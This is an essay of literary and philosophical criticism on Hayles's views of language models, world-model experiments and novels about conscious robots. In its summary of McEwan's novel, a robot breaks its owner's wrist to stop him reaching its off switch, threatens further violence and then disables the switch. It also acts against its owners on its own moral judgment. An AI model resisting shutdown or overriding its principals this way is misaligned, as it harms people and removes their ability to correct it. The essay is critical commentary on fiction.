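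Leif Weatherby goes further in *Language Machines* (2025). Hayles drew on his earlier article with Brian Justie for her point that GPT-3's words act as indexes to other words. In the book, Weatherby uses structuralism, the linguistic theory that a sign gets its value from its differences from other signs. He argues that language models have captured language as such a system, and that it works without reference. He calls the habit of defining humanity by whatever machines still can't do "remainder humanism". Hayles's fragility of reference looks like an instance, since she credits the machine with style, genre and syntax but reserves the connection to things for people.

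Weatherby's case is strong for poems, small talk and much office prose. It is weaker for a train timetable, which can be perfectly structured but useless if it lists an 8:15 train that doesn't exist. Language models also learn mostly from texts by people who were referring to things, so the models may depend on reference indirectly.

John Cayley, a poet who has made computer-generated literature for decades, raised the opposite objection in 2026, that Hayles credits machines with too much. In his view, a computer handles words only as formal items that look like words, whereas people use language with bodies and in time, at moments they cannot return to. He argues that if machine text that matches human text is enough to cause a crisis, Hayles has already assumed that a formal description can capture human language completely. He thinks a trained model lacks time as well as a model of the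 world, because it is a fixed snapshot, and that it cannot tell a story in the full sense.

Cayley's quotation about the crisis comes from Hayles's pages on McEwan's *Machines Like Me*. The robot in that novel predicts that most literature will become obsolete once people and machines can share thoughts directly, and Hayles remarks that the book anticipates the crisis without fully confronting it. She defines the crisis in terms of the differences between human and machine embodiment, and says that critics make it worse if they ignore them. Cayley's charge is therefore unfair to the essay's main argument, but it does apply to the phrase "model of language". Hayles denies that GPT-3 has a model of the world but readily grants that it has a model of language, as though language were only a pattern in written words, when by her own account of the child and the cup it is much more.

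### What Hayles says now

Hayles returned to the subject in *Bacteria to AI*, whose seventh chapter, *GPT-4*, sits between revised versions of the GPT-3 essay and the aura essay. Its subtitle is "The Leap from Correlation to Causality and Its Implications". A leap to causality would be a large concession to the view that language models have a model of the world. A system that only tracks correlations can register that "dropped" and "broke" often occur together, while one with some grasp of causes can infer that a glass would have survived if someone had caught it. Text is a better source of causal information than it may seem, because people constantly write down why things happen.

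*Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, a review from the British Society for Literature and Science, describes the chapter mostly as an exploration of creativity. Hayles imagines AI systems that find their own interesting problems in data compression, and wonders whether only other AIs could judge the resulting art. The reviewer calls parts of the preceding chapter, on GPT-3's literary abilities, "slightly dated".

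In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an essay that cites the finished book, Hayles still says, however, that such programs have "no model of the world, only a model of language". More precisely, she adds, they model language as humans use it. She says this is why they make mistakes about how to get through a space or how much a stack of coins weighs.

In the same essay, Hayles lists five criteria for cognition: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning. She argues that bacteria and plants meet them at least minimally, and that language models meet a version in which sensing is modified. Since a language model cannot sense the server farm it runs on, she says it senses a "conceptual environment" made of the representations it has constructed from its training texts. But a bacterium senses something outside itself, such as a food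 source. Using the same word for a model's relation to its own representations obscures how different the two cases are.

She also argues that language models have theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe and how they will react. She therefore thinks the models can describe the human umwelt, the world as humans can register it, from the outside, much as people describe a bat's. All earlier descriptions came from humans, so none were from the outside. The idea is appealing, but nearly all the models' information about people came from people describing themselves.

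These claims don't fit well with the old formula. Earlier in the essay, Hayles defines a model as a generalization with predictive power and survival benefits. A lioness has a model of the gazelle because she expects it to zigzag. A program that predicts how a person will respond to criticism makes the same kind of prediction about people, who are part of the world. Only the survival benefit is missing, and Hayles never uses it to explain why language models fall short.

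Hayles's own experiment supports the same conclusion. In October 2024, she asked ChatGPT 3.5 about Henry James's *The Figure in the Carpet*, in which a young critic hunts for the secret in a novelist's work. In one session, the program gave the novelist's name, Hugh Vereker, to the critic and described the novelist as nameless. Hayles suspects that the standard description of the critic as "unnamed" caused the mistake. This was a factual error about a story that exists only in words, so having a body would not have prevented it. In another session, the program listed four ways in which the story concerns the human sense of self, and Hayles writes that she would have given a student an A for that answer.

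Umwelt has become a central idea in discussions of the book. *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, includes the question of how a neural network experiences the world. In the review *Bacteria to AI*, Larsen (2026) asks whether electronic literature could be integral to understanding the umwelt of AI. Cayley doubts that AI has an umwelt, since he doesn't see how a process with no definite body could have one.

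### Looking for the world inside the model

Researchers can test for a world model more directly than by reading a program's prose. In one common method, they train a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "D3, C5", without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then check whether the state of the board can be read from the numbers inside the model. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, found that it could. When they altered the model's internal record of a square, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board.

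Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. All seven learned the layout of the board, and their internal features were very similar. But an Othello board is a tiny world with strict rules. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) came closer to Hayles's subject in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They found that Llama 2 stored the approximate latitude and longitude of places in a form that could be read with a simple formula. It had learned something like a map from text.

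Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, show how a model can predict well without such understanding. They trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. After a little more training to estimate the forces on the planets, its estimates did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best fitted them changed from one group of solar systems to another. They also tested models trained on Othello. The boards these models reconstructed were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The models seemed to have kept little beyond what they needed to predict moves.

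The Othello results are compatible, because information about the board can be present in a model even if the model doesn't rely on it for a new task. The orbit experiment also raises the question of how much a world model has to include. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them by gravity, so he had a model of the solar system that answered some questions and not others. The same is probably true of language models, which makes Hayles's choice between having a model of the world and having none too blunt. All of these experiments used models much weaker than the best current ones. The models in the orbit and Othello studies were also trained on only one narrow kind of data, whereas a general chatbot's training data includes Newton's law many times.

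Since Hayles wrote the paper, developers have also trained leading models on both images and text, so the premise that language models relate words only to words no longer holds for these models. In an endnote, Hayles mentions an early step in this direction, a project called SayCan. A language model proposed ways to deal with a spilled drink, and a second program scored each proposal by whether a robot could carry it out. Hayles approves of the aim but thinks phrases like "find a sponge" waste GPT-3's verbal abilities.

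Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team of Google researchers, tested such models in *Humanity's First Exam*. They collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had answered wrongly. On a single try, the best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. They conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show how badly it can do.

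This partly supports Hayles, because a person who knows how cups behave does not forget it when someone rewords the question. But occasional random errors could produce the lower figure without any lasting ignorance of how things work. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors occur at random, would get five tries in a row right only about 86% of the time.

The kinds of error fit her account less well. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, though the exact share depends on which questions the researchers picked. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. The models did worst when they had to say what was in a picture. If having only a model of language were still the main problem, one would expect them to do worst on written questions about everyday things.

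## Three novels about conscious robots, and the wider aura Hayles proposes

Hayles does not think GPT-3 is conscious, so she turns to novels to explore what would happen to the human aura if a machine were. A conscious robot would have a body and senses, and could learn about the world by moving around in it. But Hayles points out that it would never have had a true childhood, its emotions would not come from hormones, and it would not face death as people do. A novelist can hide these differences or use them, just as a critic can ignore or study the fact that a machine wrote a text. She believes only novelists who use the differences can teach readers how machine minds differ from human ones.

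This is too much to expect of novelists, who have to make the differences up. But a novelist can work out what people would do if they lived with a certain kind of robot, and which beliefs about themselves they would have to give up. Most of Hayles's interpretations are about these questions. The novelists also give readers different kinds of access to the robot's mind. Annalee Newitz often describes events as the robot perceives them, and Kazuo Ishiguro has the robot tell the story. Ian McEwan's narrator is the robot's owner, who can't decide whether it has a mind at all.

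### Autonomous and self-ownership

Paladin, the robot in Newitz's *Autonomous* (2017), is a soldier for the International Property Coalition, a cartel that kills to protect drug patents. The law treats him as equivalent to a human, but he is also property. Robots are supposed to work off the cost of their manufacture in ten years and then go free. Paladin has heard that he might wait twenty, and thinks he will probably die first. A museum guide explains that robot indenture "established the rights of humans to become indentured, too". People need to buy a "franchise" to work, study or move to another city, and those who can't afford one have to sell themselves.

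Hayles relates this to possessive individualism. In *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), the political theorist C. B. Macpherson used the term for a view he found in seventeenth-century English thinkers, that each person owns himself and his abilities and owes society nothing for them. John Locke based his defense of private property on this idea. If a man owns himself, he owns his labor and can sell it to acquire other things.

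David, a student in the novel, repeats a version of this theory. He says robots are expensive to make, so they begin life in debt, whereas humans enter indenture only as adults and by choice. Threezed, one of his listeners, replies, "Thanks for the little property lesson, sweetie." Threezed's mother sold him to an indenture school when he was five, and the school went broke and auctioned his contract.

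Hayles concludes that a being who is both a person and a commodity undermines the belief that conscious beings own themselves. But self-ownership also makes the trade in people look fair, because owners can normally sell what they own. Locke saw the danger and denied that anyone could sell himself into slavery. The trade doesn't require robots. In *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview with Damiani (2025), Hayles remarks that Locke's theory existed alongside indentured servitude and slavery. Newitz's robots therefore provide a new legal excuse for an injustice that already existed. The robots lower the standing of humans because companies can legally own robots, and they would do so even if they looked nothing like people.

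Hayles considers the treatment of sexuality one of the novel's most innovative features. Paladin's human partner, Eliasz, becomes aroused while riding on the robot's back at a shooting range, and Paladin detects this with sensors for heat, pressure and movement. Eliasz is ashamed because he thinks of Paladin as a man. Another robot, Fang, explains that robots have no gender and that Eliasz is anthropomorphizing. But Paladin carries a human brain, which he uses only to recognize faces, and he discovers that it came from a woman. Eliasz asks, "Shall I start calling you 'she'?" Paladin realizes that Eliasz could then touch her without shame, and says yes. Hayles draws on Judith Butler's theory that gender is a performance, and argues that Eliasz and Paladin turn his mistake about Paladin's gender into a fact.

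At the end, Eliasz resigns, buys out Paladin's contract and emigrates with her to Mars. Hayles sees "a small sliver of hope" in this. She thinks readers who sympathize with Paladin may come to imagine an aura that includes other kinds of conscious beings, each with its own kind of inner life. But the ending is darker than Hayles makes it sound, and it supports her hope only weakly. The couple get together because Eliasz overlooks Paladin's kind of inner life. Fang tells Paladin, "He doesn't see you for who you really are," and nothing in Hayles's account of the ending suggests that he learns to. Paladin's trust in him also comes from programs she can't inspect, since she is only "a user of" her own consciousness and lacks "owner privileges". Even her freedom depends on Eliasz buying out her contract.

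### Klara and the Sun and the copy of Josie

In Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), the belief at stake is that every person has an inner life that nothing could replace. Klara is a robot called an Artificial Friend. Chrissie Arthur, whom Klara calls the Mother, buys Klara as a companion for her daughter Josie. The Mother had Josie "lifted", or genetically altered to be more intelligent. The procedure made Josie seriously ill and killed her older sister, Sal. Josie's father, Paul, was a gifted engineer until his employer "substituted" him. Hayles infers from this odd word that an AI took his job.

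The word becomes more sinister when the Mother takes Josie to the city to sit for a portrait by Mr. Capaldi. Klara secretly looks at the portrait and finds a robot body made to resemble Josie. If Josie dies, Klara is to move into it and "continue" her. Because the Mother calls this copy a portrait, Hayles connects the aura of the artwork with the aura of the person. Paul asks Klara whether she believes something makes each of us special. Later he admits he hates Capaldi because he suspects Capaldi is right, and that his daughter contains "nothing there our modern tools can't excavate, copy, transfer".

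Josie recovers, so nobody needs the copy, and Klara ends up in a junkyard. Hayles complains that Ishiguro treats the loss of human uniqueness only as a loss for humans and never addresses what rights a conscious robot should have. She considers that he may want readers to be angry on Klara's behalf, as many were for the clone who narrates his *Never Let Me Go*, but she doesn't think this excuses him.

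Hayles leaves out Klara's answer to Paul, which comes in the last pages. Klara says that Capaldi searched in the wrong place, because what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her. Klara could never have reached what they felt for Josie. If so, even a perfect copy would have failed. The Mother had already tried a copy of Sal, and it did not satisfy her. Klara is a naive narrator who also believes that the Sun cured Josie, so readers don't have to accept her conclusion. But it is a serious alternative to the idea that uniqueness depends on a hidden interior, because Josie would be irreplaceable even if Capaldi could copy everything in her.

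Klara's answer also makes Hayles's complaint more pressing. If what is special about someone is in the people who love them, a robot in a junkyard has very little of it. The Mother defends Klara once, when Capaldi wants to open her up to see how her mind works. The Mother says that Klara deserves better and should have her "slow fade". Hayles quotes this phrase but doesn't mention that the Mother is protecting Klara when she uses it. Ishiguro therefore does raise the question of what robots are owed, but the answer he gives the Mother is meager, because the family can still throw Klara away even though nobody may take her apart.

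Critics also disagree about how Klara sees. When a scene is complicated, her vision splits into boxes. During a trip to a waterfall, the Mother's face fills eight of them, and her eyes are laughing cruelly in one and full of sadness in the next. Hayles reads the boxes as metaphors for Klara's feelings, not as an accurate picture of machine vision. Sumner (2023), in *Pixel, Partition, Persona*, relates them to face-recognition software. In an early scene, Klara sees kindness and sadness in the store manager's eyes but says she "detected" anger and frustration around her mouth. Sumner takes the verb as a hint that Klara may be misreading the manager, since software meant to recognize emotions from faces is unreliable.

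There is evidence for both views. At a party for lifted children, the boxes that contain some rowdy boys turn "a sickly yellow", and Klara notices "an anxiety across my view of them", which fits Hayles's interpretation. But at the waterfall the emotions in the boxes are the Mother's, and they conflict because her motives conflict. Hayles also says that in a real machine each box would match a feature of an object. But some image-recognition programs divide every picture into a fixed grid, whatever it contains, which is closer to what Klara describes. Sumner makes the better case for the novel by Hayles's own standard, because on Sumner's reading Ishiguro uses the difference between a robot's perception and a person's.

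### Machines Like Me and the death of Adam

McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019) is set in an alternative 1982, in which Britain has lost the Falklands War and the mathematician Alan Turing is still alive and has made great advances in AI. Charlie Friend spends an inheritance on Adam, one of twenty-five advanced robots, and lets his neighbor Miranda choose half of Adam's personality. Charlie and Miranda become lovers. Adam then sleeps with her too, and tells Charlie that he can't help loving her because "I was made to love her". When Charlie reaches for the off switch on Adam's neck, Adam breaks his wrist. Adam apologizes but warns that next time he will take off the whole arm, and soon afterwards he disables the switch.

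Hayles uses this novel to examine the belief that humans are intellectually and morally superior to machines. Turing tells Charlie that three of the robots have destroyed their own bodies or minds. He suspects they can't bear a world in which people let millions die of curable diseases. Hayles sees a possible benefit in losing the human aura, because such robots could force people to face the evidence against their own superiority.

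Hayles says little about what happens when Adam acts on his principles, except that Charlie and Miranda see it as a "double betrayal". Adam gives away the money he made trading for Charlie and gives the police proof that Miranda lied in court. She had accused a man of raping her when he had raped her friend, who later killed herself. Adam's evidence sends Miranda to prison and endangers the couple's plan to adopt a small boy. Charlie kills Adam with a hammer. When Charlie later brings the body to Turing, Turing tells him that Adam "was sentient" and "had a self", and hopes that such a killing will one day be a serious crime.

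"Hurrah for Turing, I want to say," Hayles writes, and she assumes that McEwan agrees with him. She has some reason to, since Charlie considers Turing the greatest living Englishman and leaves without answering him. But McEwan also shows the harm that Adam's honesty does. In the same conversation, Turing admits that nobody knows how to teach a machine when a lie is justified, and one of his examples is a lie that puts a rapist in prison. McEwan may well agree that Charlie did something terrible and still think that Adam judged Miranda badly, since killing someone is murder even if he is self-righteous.

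Hayles also goes further than Turing by concluding that conscious robots must have the same rights as humans. Turing's comparison is with pets. He says that anyone who doubts that other creatures are conscious should "ask any dog owner". His speech is a good argument for protecting Adam, but it doesn't establish equality, since many countries punish cruelty to dogs without giving them the same rights as humans. Turing is also surer of Adam's consciousness than Charlie, who had decided that whatever inner life the robots had "couldn't be ours to verify".

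### Who would have an aura

Hayles ends by proposing to separate aura from human dominance. She would extend it to animals and to conscious robots, if they ever exist. She says people who love animals already give them an aura when they regard them as unique and irreplaceable. She also wants the human aura to include respect for cognition wherever it occurs, "in humans, animals, plants, or computational media".

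She gives a different reason each time. Robots qualify by being conscious, animals by being irreplaceable to someone, and plants and computers by having cognition. These reasons often lead to different answers:

| Case | Conscious? | Irreplaceable to someone? | Cognitive in Hayles's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family's dog | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stray dog nobody knows | Yes | No | Yes |
| A widow's wedding ring | No | Yes | No |
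| A pea plant | Probably not | Rarely | Yes |
| GPT-3 | Not in Hayles's view | Rarely | Yes |

The stray dog is the most awkward case for Hayles's remark about people who love animals. She surely doesn't mean that it has no aura until somebody adopts it. Her proposal is easier to defend if consciousness gives an animal its value and love is only how people notice it. Respect for cognition could then be a weaker attitude that people owe to many things without an aura. On this reading, GPT-3 would deserve some respect, but not the standing of a person or a dog.

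Even this weaker attitude applies to a wide range of things. In *Unthought*, Hayles defined cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". By the criteria she later added, bacteria are at least minimally cognitive, and a spam filter that learns from its mistakes might be too. Doctors prescribe antibiotics that kill billions of bacteria, so respecting bacteria can't mean much more than not destroying them for no reason.

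It is also hard to say where cognition begins. In *Cognitive Modes*, Hayles describes an 1853 experiment in which the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and put acid on their bellies. Each frog wiped at the acid with a leg, and if he cut that leg off, the frog used the other. Hayles classes this response as automatic and therefore not cognitive. But switching legs looks fairly flexible, and Pflüger took it as a sign of consciousness in the spinal cord.

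### Her changing view of machine consciousness

In the aura essay, Hayles is "not persuaded" that artificial consciousness will ever be possible, though she doesn't rule it out. She thinks it would take a leap in hardware or software. One possible route she gives is SyNAPSE, a project to build chips modeled on mammals' brains, with a million electronic neurons on each. She says each chip has 5.4 billion transistors, the most on any chip. By 2020, Apple was selling laptops with chips that had about three times as many.

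By April 2025, Hayles was less doubtful. She told Damiani that if GPT-4.5 was closer to being conscious than any earlier system, "conscious synthetic intelligence" might not be far away. In the 2023 essay, she had said that a conscious machine would need a model of the world, or at least the means to build one, and had imagined it with a body. Now she thought a language model might become conscious before any robot did.

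Hayles is more cautious in *Cognitive Modes*, where she writes that language models have a kind of awareness, but one so unlike a human's that she prefers not to call it consciousness. She also denies that they have selves in the human sense, partly because they lack emotions and long-term memory. Some chatbots can now carry information from one conversation to another, although storing facts about a user is much less than remembering a life. When The Good Robot's hosts asked her in June 2025 how she defined machine consciousness, she talked mostly about whether language models can create meaning.

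Hayles also told Damiani that consciousness has many gradations, so it is a mistake to treat it as something a being either has or lacks. This complicates her proposal, because to extend the aura to conscious robots she has to either say how much consciousness is enough or let aura come in degrees as well.

In *Bacteria to AI*, Hayles gave the essay a new subtitle, "Three Fictions of Conscious Robots", which describes its contents better than the old one. She also updated the text. For example, a sentence Larsen quotes from the book refers to large language models (LLMs), where the essay referred to GPT-3.

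A more important change comes in a later chapter, where Hayles asks people to see themselves as guardians responsible for "the welfare of all cognitive beings, biological as well as technical". In the essay, she thought the novels cast doubt on human claims, including the right to stewardship over other species. She now brings stewardship back as a duty, and a demanding one, because a guardian has to know what is good for those in her care. This is clear enough for a forest, which can flourish or die. But Hayles says in *Cognitive Modes* that language models have no emotions, desires or preferences, so she would have to explain what could be good or bad for one.
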